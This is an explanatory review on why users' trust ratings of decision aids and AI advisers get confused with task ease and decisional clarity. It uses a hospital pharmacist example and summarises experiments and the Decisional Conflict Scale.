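# Trust in decision aids, task ease and decisional clarity: why they are confused and how to measure them separately

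## What are trust, task ease and decisional clarity?

A decision aid is a system that gives advice or information about a choice the user still makes. Examples include software that recommends confirming or rejecting a prescription and a chatbot that compares two pension plans for someone choosing between them. Researchers and developers often evaluate such an aid by asking users how much they trust it. The answers depend partly on the aid, but they may also depend on how easy the task felt or how clear the choice seemed, and a single trust score does not separate these influences.

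In a study that Yang Lu describes in *Clinical decision support*, participants confirm or reject prescriptions in a mock-up of the web tools they know from work. Clicking on a prescription brings up the patient's profile, the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and the participants report their own trust. Suppose a pharmacist reviews twenty prescriptions this way and rates her trust in the aid six out of seven. She may have noticed that its recommendations were nearly always right. But perhaps the prescriptions were routine, with standard doses for common complaints, and she would have found them easy without help. Or perhaps the explanations made each decision feel settled, so that she knew what to do and could say why, whether or not it was right. She could have given the same rating for any of these reasons.

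### Trust, reliability and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in a machine. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be another person or a piece of automation.

Lee and See drew on research about people in organisations, above all *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They distinguished trust from several related concepts. Trust is a willingness to take a risk, which is separate from actually taking it. Cooperation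 can happen without trust, as when an employee works with a colleague she distrusts because a manager would punish any foul play. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but nobody wants to bring him bad news because they know how he will react.

The two accounts differ on what kind of thing trust is. Lee and See class Mayer's willingness as an intention, whereas they prefer to call trust an attitude. They use a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See argue that researchers who treat trust as an intention or a behaviour may confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do.

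Both accounts require that the person has something at stake. Mayer and colleagues hold that the need for trust arises only in a risky situation, and Lee and See add that trust plays no part where a person does not depend on the agent. A pharmacist who can see at a glance that a prescription is fine hardly depends on the aid. On either definition, she then has little occasion to trust or distrust it, though she will still complete the trust rating. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions, and neither paper discusses it.

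Perceived reliability is the user's belief about how often the aid is right. Lee and See list three grounds for trusting automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. Perceived reliability belongs under performance, and is one of the beliefs that contribute to trust. A pharmacist may believe that an aid is right nine times in ten and still refuse to depend on it for a drug where one mistake could kill. She perceives the aid as reliable but has little trust in it for that drug.

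Some evidence suggests that users' answers separate the two. When participants in *Engaging with AI* (2025) saw how confident the AI was in each suggestion, they rated its accuracy higher (p = 0.039). Their trust fell slightly, but chance could easily explain the drop (p = 0.206). This evidence is thin, because failing to detect a change in trust does not prove that there was none. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke that points the same way. Giving users information about an expert system helped them judge its reliability but did little to change their willingness to take its advice.

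Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, find it difficult, and perhaps not even desirable, to separate trust from expectations of what a system can do, though they accept that ratings of the two do not match perfectly. The distinction is still useful for evaluating an aid, because an evaluator can check a belief about accuracy against a count of the aid's errors but has no such count for an attitude.

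Trust measures also differ in when users give them. Users give an in-task trust rating while working, usually after a single decision or piece of advice. An overall reliability rating is a judgement of how often the system is right across cases, usually given at the end. In-task ratings of the same system can vary a good deal. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used one AI agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks, and they trusted it significantly less with drafting email than with three of the other four. Email was also the task on which they most wanted to approve the agent's actions, apparently because they disliked the idea of it doing something irreversible without permission. If trust is defined to include vulnerability, lower trust is to be expected there, so the difference need not mean that the students were confused.

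Reliance is behaviour that follows or uses the system's advice. It often goes with trust, but Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, point to cases of "reliance without trust". For example, a pharmacist with forty people in the queue may accept every recommendation because she has no time to do anything else. Lee and See describe the reverse, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

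Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may perform well, but is merely complying because she never distinguishes good advice from bad.

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use resolution to mean how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user with poor resolution gives almost the same rating to an aid that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity describes whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. Usage in the field is looser.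 Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as the relation between reliability and users' reliance, which is a behaviour, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

### Task ease and ease of use

Task ease is how little effort the user feels in doing the task. It can differ from how often people get the task wrong. For example, a trick question can feel easy even though most people get it wrong. Psychologists also use a narrower term, processing fluency, for the felt ease of perceiving or thinking about something, such as a sentence in clear print.

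Ease of use is about the tool. TheoryHub's *Technology Acceptance Model* gives Davis's standard 1989 definition, which is how far a person believes that using a particular system takes no effort. Task ease can be high when ease of use is low, and vice versa. A pharmacist might have to click through six screens and log in twice to confirm an ordinary course of antibiotics, which is an easy task with an awkward tool. With a better tool, she might see everything about a patient on one page and still struggle for ten minutes to decide whether two of his heart drugs are safe together.

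Some researchers ask about the task, the tool and trust separately. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is a study of tools that help people judge whether an AI's answers are true. Its survey participants rated the task using the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used workload questionnaire with items such as "How mentally demanding was the task?" They rated the tool on items adapted from Davis, including one on how easy it was to become skilful at using the supporting information. A separate short scale measured trust and included the statement "I could trust the AI tool".

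Measuring trust and usability with separate questions does not guarantee that the answers will be distinct. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants made 120 decisions with an automated adviser and then rated their workload, their trust and the system's usability. Trust and perceived usability correlated strongly. However, the calculation pooled people who had used versions of the adviser that differed in reliability, so part of the correlation may reflect people rating a better adviser higher on both scales. A correlation like this is a reason to check a scale's discriminant validity, which is whether it measures something different from what related scales measure.

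### Decisional clarity and decision confidence

Decisional clarity is the feeling of knowing what to choose and why, whether or not the choice is right. This is a working definition, because research on AI advice has no settled meaning for the phrase and no standard scale for measuring it. The nearest established measure is the Decisional Conflict Scale, from medicine. According to O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993), the questionnaire covers people's uncertainty in choosing between options, what contributes to it (feeling uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their own values), and whether they feel they have decided well. In *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), 909 people answered it while deciding about a flu vaccination or breast cancer screening.

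That scale was a response to the lack of instruments for evaluating patient decision aids. It is closely related to decisional clarity but broader, since somebody can know exactly what she wants to do and why, and still feel unsupported by her doctor and family. Because the scale measures how people feel about a decision, a low conflict score does not prove that they chose well.

Clarity is easy to confuse with task ease because both feel like an absence of trouble, but either can occur without the other. A pharmacist may spend half an hour working out the dose for a premature baby and finish with no doubt about the answer or the reasons for it. She may then choose between two interchangeable brands of paracetamol with little effort, yet have no idea why she should prefer either.

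Decision confidence is the user's estimate of how likely their decision is to be correct. Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016), in *Confidence and certainty*, likewise define confidence as the probability that a decision is correct, and they argue for distinguishing it from certainty, although the two sound like one concept. Often, however, a decision has no correct answer. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* notes that research on how well people judge their own decisions has dealt almost exclusively with tasks that have a right answer, such as memory tests and trivia questions, though people also reflect on decisions that have none. A patient choosing between a daily tablet and a monthly injection may be entirely clear that she wants the injection, and why, but it makes little sense to ask her how likely she is to be correct.

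A person can also be confident without clarity, and decision aids make this likely. Suppose the pharmacist cannot follow the aid's reasoning about a rare drug but has seen it get nine out of ten such cases right. She accepts its recommendation and puts her chance of being correct at 90%. If a colleague asks why the decision is right, she can only say that the aid recommended it.

Confidence and task ease tend to go together, which makes them harder to tell apart in data. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people were less likely to use AI when they found tasks easier and when they were more confident in their answers. A researcher who had recorded only one of these could not have said which accounted for the lower use.

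### A running example

Later comparisons will use the following invented figures. An aid recommends one of two options in every case, and one of the options is correct. Some cases are easy for the user and others are hard.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | 90% | 90% |
| The user alone is right | 95% | 60% |

"Easy" and "hard" describe how difficult the cases are for the user, and the example assumes that they feel that way to her too. The aid is equally accurate on both kinds. Within each kind, the user's errors and the aid's errors are independent, so knowing that the user got a case wrong doesn't help predict whether the aid did. Because there are only two options, the user and the aid must have chosen the same answer when both are wrong.

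Because the aid's accuracy is the same in both columns, a user who knew that accuracy would give the same overall reliability rating after a day of easy cases as after a day of hard ones. Real trust scores may be less steady. Everett and colleagues point out that people can misjudge whether a system is trustworthy, in either direction. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants' trust in delegating to AI correlated with their understanding and their feelings, but not with the graded completeness or validity of what they produced. The participant least comfortable with delegating, a designer without expertise in the task, delivered a notebook that was 63% complete and rated their own success, confidence and understanding at one out of five. The study suggests that a trust score is a poor substitute for measuring the quality of the work, but it cannot show that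 an easier session would have raised trust, because the researchers measured trust before the session.

Suppose a hospital tests the aid in January, mostly on hard prescriptions, and again in June, mostly on easy ones. The aid is right 90% of the time in both months, but the average trust score rises from 4.5 to 5.5 out of seven. A manager could easily take the higher score as a sign that the aid has improved and tell the pharmacists to check its recommendations less often. When the hard prescriptions come back, the aid will still make as many mistakes as before.

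## Why might an easy task make an aid seem trustworthy?

In the hospital example, the average trust score rose by one point when the prescriptions became easier, although the aid was right just as often as before. Ease and trust can rise together in at least four ways, and only some of them involve a mistake by the user.

The pharmacists may have misread the ease of their work and given the aid credit for it when the questionnaire asked about the aid. Or trust may have made the work easier, since a pharmacist who trusts the aid can accept its recommendations without checking them. The hospital's aid did not change, so its quality can't explain the scores there, though in other settings a good aid both saves its users trouble and earns their trust. Finally, ease may be fair evidence about the aid, because a pharmacist who already knows the answer to a routine case can see whether the aid got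 it right, which she can't do with a case that baffles her.

All four explanations could apply to the same group of users, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one factor and holds the others constant.

| Why ease and trust go together | The cases become easier | Users hear that the aid has an excellent record |
|---|---|---|
| Users misread ease as trust | Trust rises, unless users notice that the cases are easy | Trust rises, but the work feels no easier |
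| Trusting users defer, which saves effort | Trust stays the same | Trust rises and the work feels easier |
| A good aid causes both | Trust stays the same | Trust rises, but the work feels no easier |
| Ease is evidence about the aid | Trust rises if the aid gets the easy cases right and falls if it gets them wrong | Trust rises, but the work feels no easier |

The aid is the same in both columns. The predictions are inferences from the four explanations, and none of the experiments below tests them all.

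### How people misread ease

The best-developed account of this kind of mistake comes from several decades of research on processing fluency, reviewed by Schwarz (2021). Clear print, a familiar accent and prior knowledge can all make information easier to take in, while tiredness and distraction can make it harder. Reviews by Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) and others found that these sources of ease or difficulty influence judgement in much the same way, which Schwarz attributes to the similar experiences they produce. A person can therefore notice that something is easy without being able to tell why.

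The feeling of ease is mildly pleasant. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people looked at degraded drawings of common objects, and the muscle used for smiling was more active when an earlier image had made the drawing easier to recognise. The feeling also carries information, which people interpret using whatever everyday theory the question brings to mind. They know, correctly, that familiar things are easier to process and that things shown for longer are easier to see. When asked whether they have seen an item before, they tend to "recognise" a new one that is very clear. When asked how long an item was on the screen, they overestimate the time for items they have seen before. Once they have an answer that seems good enough, they rarely look for another explanation.

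A question about trust could work in the same way. Most people reasonably believe that good advice makes a decision easier. A pharmacist who has just finished twenty easy prescriptions and then reads "How much do you trust this aid?" could readily conclude that the aid made them easy. This extrapolates from Schwarz's review, which deals mainly with consumers' judgements.

The effect shrinks or disappears when people notice another source for the feeling, which psychologists call discounting. A font that is hard to read normally affects people's choices, but not once they realise that the font is causing the difficulty. Similarly, a bad mood stops affecting unrelated judgements when people attribute it to the rain. The effect can also grow, as when people found it easy to recall something despite music that was supposed to distract them, and the ease influenced their judgement more. A pharmacist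 who knows that today's prescriptions are routine should therefore give the aid less credit for an easy day, whereas one who fills prescriptions easily in a noisy dispensary may give it more.

People also vary in how much weight they give to such feelings. Researchers often study this by asking participants to recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they are. Those who recall many examples have more evidence of being assertive, yet they tend to rate themselves lower because recalling so many was hard. This pattern is stronger when people are distracted and weaker when the topic matters to them personally or they are keen to be accurate. That suggests a pharmacist with a long queue would be more likely to misread ease than one with time to think. Ease can still affect people who think carefully, by making them more confident in the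 thoughts they have had.

*How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with trust games, in which a participant decides how much money to give another player, who may or may not return some of it. Participants gave more when the other player's username was easy to pronounce. In the group's earlier work, people put more trust in charts that were easy to read, such as those without heavy grid lines, both in a trust game and in ratings. The effect isn't universal. In a study of faces, people rated those showing one clear emotion as more trustworthy than those showing a mixture, but the difference vanished when the emotions varied in dominance, as anger and sadness do.

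In the studies of names, charts and faces, people were judging the same thing that was easy to process. A chart with faint grid lines is easy to read because of how it was drawn, so giving the chart credit is at least partly justified, even if the data behind it are no better. Routine prescriptions are easy for reasons unrelated to the aid. Their ease could raise trust in the aid only if people's experience of the task affected how they judged the aid, which those studies did not test.

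### Do people trust an aid more when the task is easier?

A few experiments have varied the difficulty of a task and measured trust in the AI that helped with it. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) asked people to search a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city. Once a participant had tagged three posts, the AI began suggesting ten others at a time. About 36% of the posts concerned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard version. Among the 307 participants who had AI help, trust in the AI was slightly higher on the easy task. The researchers had expected more trust on the hard task, where help is more useful.

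This is weak evidence that ease raises trust. The reported effect size was close to zero (0.008), and the p-value of 0.04 came from a one-tailed test in the direction opposite to the researchers' prediction. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would have given about 0.08. The study measured trust with a single item, agreement with the statement "I trusted AVA throughout the investigation", where AVA was the system.

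The AI's suggestions were also less accurate on the hard task, which may be why participants trusted them a little less. Ha and colleagues found almost no correlation between the accuracy of the suggestions participants received and the trust they reported (r = 0.05). This makes accuracy a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the trust measure was blunt.

Participants' behaviour did change. They took up 57% of the batches of suggestions on the hard task and 50% on the easy one. They also accepted irrelevant suggestions about twice as often on the hard task, though the rate was low on both (3.0% against 1.5%).

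Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, found a similar split. They had 258 people plan trips with an AI's help and varied how much information the task involved and how unpredictable the outcome was. When the task was complex and uncertain, people relied on the AI more and less appropriately, but their trust did not change. If difficulty reduced trust as well as ease, trust should have dropped here, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

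A third experiment changed how easy the work was by changing the aid. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the study with 120 decisions, 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. The automated adviser recommended one and displayed its scores for both. Half of the participants also saw how it had calculated the scores, such as how much fuel consumption it had added for a hazard on a vehicle's route. Separately, the researchers made the adviser right in 65% of cases for some participants and 90% for others.

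| | Effect of more transparency | Effect of higher reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | Fell from 57.6 to 53.0 | No significant change |
| Time per correct decision | Fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | Fell from 17.2 to 14.3 seconds |
| Usability (0 to 100) | Rose from 60.3 to 64.8 | Rose from 56.3 to 68.7 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No significant change | Rose from 2.30 to 3.14 |

The people with the more transparent adviser worked faster and with less effort. They were also better at accepting correct advice while spotting whether the information behind it was accurate. Yet they trusted the adviser no more than the others did. If people readily mistake ease for trust, this was a good opportunity for them to do so, because the adviser really did make the task easier.

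However, these participants learned after every decision whether the adviser had been right, so they had 120 results to judge it by and little need to consult their feelings. The drop in workload was also small. And transparency may have raised trust by making the work easier while lowering it by making the adviser's mistakes easier to see.

These three experiments are also not enough to dismiss misread ease because each gave one group only the easy version and another only the hard one. Schwarz reports that people respond much more to changes in ease than to a steady level of it, and that studies find stronger effects when ease changes from one item to the next. A pharmacist who turns from a difficult prescription to a simple one may notice the relief and credit the aid, even if pharmacists who see only simple prescriptions do not. For whole sessions that are uniformly easy or hard, the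 results so far suggest that the effect is small or absent, and they give a hospital no reason to expect a full-point rise from easier cases alone.

### When trust or a good aid comes first

The reliability results in the vehicle experiment are consistent with a good aid causing both ease and trust. People reached correct decisions sooner with the more accurate adviser, and they trusted it much more. An evaluator who pooled all the participants might attribute the higher trust to ease when the better adviser had caused both. The same mistake is possible with this study's correlation between trust and usability. However, the evidence for ease here is speed, since the difference in reported workload was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

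The same results also fit the idea that trust makes work easier. People who find an adviser reliable may stop checking it and so finish sooner. Participants who saw the adviser's workings showed some sign of this. They correctly rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% adviser, but only 65% of those from the 90% adviser. In both conditions they had the information to catch the errors, and the researchers suspect that they looked at it less carefully when the adviser was usually right.

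Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose how to use an AI's answer by weighing effort against what they stand to gain by being right, though not necessarily consciously. Someone given an answer can do the task herself, check the answer or just accept it. Doing the task and checking both take effort, whereas accepting takes almost none.

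They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and an AI that picked the correct exit 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted wrong answers more often on a medium-sized maze than on a small one. On the largest mazes, a highlighted path reduced this overreliance, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. In another of their studies, paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

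These findings support one part of the explanation, that people defer to save effort. They don't show that trust makes people defer, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to exclude the influence of trust, for example by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the main task. The findings also help explain why harder tasks increased reliance in the trip-planning and epidemic studies without raising trust. Accepting advice saves more effort when the task is hard, so a person may rely more on an aid without trusting it more.

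If trust and ease are linked because people who trust an aid defer to it, the link should be strongest on hard tasks, where deferring saves the most effort. A pharmacist who trusts the aid gains little by skipping the check on an easy prescription. The link should also weaken if she has to choose her own answer before she sees the aid's, because by then she has already done the work.

### When ease is fair evidence about the aid

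Ease is sometimes good evidence about an aid. Schwarz notes that people's everyday theories about what makes thinking easy are mostly correct, and that people go wrong when they apply them to the wrong case. If an aid condenses a patient's long history into three relevant lines, it has made the task easier, which is a good reason to call it useful. That ease is a weaker reason to call the aid reliable, because a wrong recommendation with a neat summary would be just as easy to accept.

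A better argument is that easy cases let the user check the aid. A pharmacist who knows the standard dose of a common antibiotic can tell at once whether the aid's recommendation is right. On this view, ease should raise trust in an aid that gets the easy cases right and lower trust in one that gets them wrong.

Two experiments in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid support the second half of this prediction. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. In the second, it could also raise false alarms. In both experiments, people who saw the aid make mistakes on easy trials, rather than difficult ones, trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

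Whether that reaction is sensible depends on the aid. If the cases that are hard for people are also hard for the aid, one that fails on easy cases will probably do even worse on hard ones. But software can miss something that any person would spot and still do well on cases where people struggle. In the running example, the aid is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard cases, so an error on an easy case is no worse a sign than an error on a hard one, though it is easier to see.

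### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

On most days nobody tells the pharmacist whether the aid was right. What she can observe is whether it agreed with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that agreement is a usable clue to an adviser's accuracy, provided that the two parties judge independently and do better than chance. Two people who are always right will always agree. If the user is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and there are only two options, they agree with probability

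a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

The first part covers the cases in which both are right, and the second covers those in which both are wrong. In the running example, the pharmacist and the aid agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of easy cases and 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58% of hard ones. A pharmacist who treated agreement as a measure of accuracy would be ignoring her own errors. She would rate the same aid far higher after an easy day, even if she paid no attention to how easy the cases felt. If she knew that she gets only 60% of the hard cases right, she could calculate the aid's true accuracy from the 58%: (0.58 − 0.40) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 90%.

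Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people take their own confidence into account when they judge an adviser, rather than just counting agreements. If an adviser disagrees with someone who is 80% sure of her answer, she can reason that the adviser has a 20% chance of being right. If she is only guessing, she learns very little from the disagreement. This method gives most weight to the cases she feels sure about, which will often be the easy ones.

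Their second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. Forty-six participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and decided which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person would be right about 70% of the time. After each answer, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could then change their answer or their confidence. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. After every second block, participants rated the advisers on accuracy, trustworthiness and similar qualities. The researchers combined these ratings into one trust score.

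Two of the advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The researchers achieved this by controlling how often each adviser agreed with the participant's wrong answers. In ten typical trials, the participant got seven right. The accurate adviser who often disagreed and the inaccurate one who often agreed both agreed with the participant on an average of 5.5 of those seven. On the three errors, the accurate adviser agreed only 0.5 times on average and the inaccurate one 2.5 times, so the inaccurate adviser was worse because it shared more of the participant's mistakes.

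With feedback, participants trusted accurate advisers more (F(1,22) = 21.36, p < 0.001). They also placed more trust in advisers who often agreed with them, though this effect was smaller (F(1,22) = 5.62, p = 0.02). Without feedback, agreement had a strong effect on trust ratings (F(1,22) = 18.91, p < 0.001), but accuracy had no detectable effect (F < 1). The effect of accuracy differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.005). Even without feedback, though, accurate advisers moved participants' answers slightly more than inaccurate ones did (p = 0.05).

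Pescetelli and Yeung represented their advisers with photographs of human faces and recorded human voices, and people may judge AI advice differently. They also held difficulty steady, so they did not compare easy tasks with hard ones. Their experiment supports the claim that agreement raises trust, and it follows arithmetically that ease raises agreement. Together, these claims suggest that easy work could plausibly raise trust in an aid that has not improved, but this remains an inference.

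In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues found that trainee teachers reported more trust in an AI's predictions when those predictions agreed with their own decisions. The 59 trainees predicted students' final grades from eight facts about each student, such as earlier marks and hours of study. They made 25 predictions with the AI's help and never learned the true grades. After each one, they rated their trust in the AI's prediction and their confidence in their own decision on seven-point scales. Among trainees who saw the AI's prediction before deciding, trust averaged 6.04 when the two agreed and 4.41 when they did not. Among those who first made an attempt alone, the averages were 5.89 and 4.12.

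Confidence was also higher when the trainees and the AI agreed, although almost all of the difference came from the group that made a first attempt alone (5.68 against 5.26). Trainees who were more confident also trusted the AI more (standardised coefficient 0.68). But greater confidence was associated with larger errors in the predictions, so the confidence that accompanied trust was a poor guide to accuracy.

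It's less clear what caused what. Wang and colleagues did not control when the AI agreed with a trainee. Trainees who saw the AI's prediction first and trusted it would often have adopted it, and in those cases trust produced the agreement. The researchers also asked about trust and confidence at the same time, after the decision, and fitted a model in which confidence leads to trust. The correlation would look much the same if trusting the AI had made the trainees more confident.

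## Why might a clear choice be mistaken for a reliable aid?

The trainee teachers who felt surer of their own predictions also trusted the AI more. After a decision, a user can make three judgements that may feel much alike: that she knows what she wants to choose, that her choice is correct, and that the aid is reliable. The first is about her own mind, the second depends on the case in front of her, and the third depends on how often the aid is right across many cases.

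If the pharmacist's decision is correct and the aid recommended it, the aid was right this time, which is modest evidence that it is reliable. Knowing what she wants to do is much weaker evidence, because she could know that and still be wrong. To conclude from a clear choice that the aid is reliable, she has to assume that the choice is correct because it is clear, and that one success is typical of the aid.

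### Knowing what you think and thinking you are right

Psychologists who study attitudes (people's evaluations of a person, object or issue) distinguish clarity from correctness. In *Unpacking Attitude Certainty*, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) define clarity as the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness as the sense that the attitude is valid. Someone can be sure that she opposes a new bypass while admitting that a traffic engineer might prove her wrong.

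The first experiment used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that vary together, and supported treating being clear about an attitude and being sure it is correct as separate. The next two experiments showed that they can have different causes. People became clearer about an attitude when they expressed it repeatedly, and surer that it was correct when they received feedback about how far others shared it. In a fourth experiment, clarity and sureness of being correct each made people more resistant to messages arguing against their attitude.

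A decision aid could affect either how clear a patient is about her preference or how correct she feels it is. If an aid repeatedly asks what matters to her, she may become clearer about her preference without learning anything about the treatments. If it recommends what she already favours, it may make her feel that she is correct, much as feedback from other people can. This application to decision aids is an inference. Attitude clarity is also narrower than decisional clarity, since a person can know what she favours without being able to say why.

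### The Decisional Conflict Scale

The Decisional Conflict Scale, the nearest established measure of decisional clarity, contains 16 statements in five groups, or subscales.

| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know the benefits of each option" |
| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me" |
| Support | 3 | "I have enough advice to make a choice" |
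| Uncertainty | 3 | "I feel sure about what to choose" |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I expect to stick with my decision" |

People answer each statement on a scale from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The researcher adds up the answers, divides by 16 and multiplies by 25, which gives a score from 0 to 100. According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to go ahead with their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about acting.

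Decisional clarity corresponds most closely to the values clarity and uncertainty subscales. However, one of the three uncertainty statements, "This decision is easy for me to make", is about ease. A patient's high opinion of the aid may also lead her to agree that she has enough advice. So if people with lower conflict scores trust an aid more, the wording of the scale could explain some of that link. A ten-item version for people with limited reading skills drops the statement about ease but keeps the questions about feeling sure and being clear about the best choice. Its uncertainty subscale is a better starting point for measuring clarity separately from ease.

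The scores are somewhat related to how well people decide. In one study that O'Connor cites, people were three times as likely to fail a knowledge test about their options and five times as likely to express regret for each one-unit rise in conflict.

The main dispute is whether a good decision aid should lower the decisional conflict score. Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the Objectives of Decision Aids*, questioned judging aids by whether they lower conflict. Vickers took up their argument ten years later, writing that weighing outcomes and personal goals properly may increase conflict, so more conflict need not mean that the aid has failed.

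Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018), in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*, consider what doctors call a toss-up, where two treatments are about equally good for a particular patient. An aid that tells her this may leave her less sure what to choose, which worsens her score, while an aid that exaggerates one treatment's advantages may make her feel sure, which improves it. Kaltoft and colleagues call this a bias towards "false clarity".

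Honest doubt can raise a patient's total score by a large amount compared with the benefits that trials usually find. If she moves one step towards disagreement on each of the three uncertainty statements, her total rises by 3 ÷ 16 × 25 = 4.7 points. In the 42 trials that a Cochrane review pooled, decision aids lowered the total by an average of 7.2 points, so this small increase in doubt would cancel almost two-thirds of the average benefit.

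Kaltoft and colleagues also examined 20 trials that reported all five subscales. Uncertainty had the worst score of the five in 18 of the 20 groups that used an aid and 12 of the 20 that received usual care. In five trials, people with the aid were more uncertain than people without it, and in three of those five they also felt better informed. An aid that showed patients their options were closely matched could produce this combination. But the scores don't show whether the patients were right to be unsure, and in most of the trials the aid reduced uncertainty.

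In a comment on Vickers's article, Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) accept that people making rational decisions should not avoid conflict. But they argue that it should eventually give way to certainty about the final choice, through either a doctor's clear recommendation or the patient's own careful thought. On this view, a high conflict score can be a good sign halfway through a decision and a bad one at the end. The review *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies did not report when in the process they had measured conflict, so readers often cannot tell which of the two a high score is.

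The reply is strongest when more thought would reveal a better option. It is weaker for a toss-up, because a patient who has thought carefully about two equally good treatments has no reason to feel sure that either is best. Even if the reply is right that certainty is the proper goal of a decision, a patient who feels certain may still have decided badly.

### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

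The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that a feeling of clarity could lead people to accept something false. He uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that goes with understanding, whether or not the person understands.

1. People have limited time and attention, so they have to leave most questions before they have investigated them fully.
2. They therefore need a quick way of judging that they have thought enough.
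3. The sense of clarity is one of the signals they use. They take confusion as a reason to continue and clarity as a reason to stop.
4. Clarity can occur without understanding. To be certain that she fully understood something, a person would have to carry out the exhaustive investigation that the shortcut lets her avoid.
5. If something feels clear to a person before she reaches its flaws, she is therefore likely to stop too early and miss them.

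The argument depends most on the claim that people use clarity as a signal to stop inquiring. Nguyen presents this as a supposition, which he thinks explains findings from psychology, history and sociology. He concludes only that it is plausible and calls for more empirical research. He also allows that people use other signals and can change which ones they rely on.

The closest psychological evidence he cites concerns processing fluency, which he regards as one small part of clarity. He concedes that people may seem unlikely to abandon an important question just because an idea was easy to process. But a fuller imitation of understanding would be more persuasive. People who understand a subject can sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A set of ideas that makes all of this feel easy can therefore seem like understanding, and such a set is easier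 to design if it doesn't have to be true.

Nobody has to intend any deception. Nguyen describes a database at a university where he once worked. It linked students' test scores to the official learning outcomes for each class, and those to the outcomes of the department and the university. He could see exactly how his class supported the university's stated values, and could immediately produce a justification for his teaching. He worries that people who can do so much with such numbers will stop asking whether the numbers measure education well.

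### A clear recommendation that is wrong

Suppose the aid recommends confirming an antibiotic for a 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection. It gives three short reasons: the drug suits the infection, the dose is standard, and it does not interact with her other medicines. All three are true. But the antibiotic works poorly in people with weak kidneys, and the aid has used last year's blood test. Yesterday's result, on another page, shows that her kidneys have since become much worse.

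The pharmacist can follow the reasons and repeat them to the doctor, so nothing confuses her. If Nguyen is right, she is likely to confirm the prescription without opening the other page. She then knows what she wants to choose and why, and wrongly believes that her choice is correct.

Nguyen's argument does not fully explain why a user would rate a clear aid as reliable. One possible reason, which Nguyen suggests himself, is that non-experts often judge expertise by how well someone explains things, so a clear source can seem more expert than it is. Another is that clear explanations may lead the user to check less and so miss more of the aid's errors. If the aid is wrong about ten of 100 prescriptions and she checks carefully, she might find six errors, and the aid will seem to have been right 94 times. If she checks less, she might find only three, and it will seem to have been right 97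 times. Unless somebody tells her about the errors she missed, checking less will make the aid seem more reliable.

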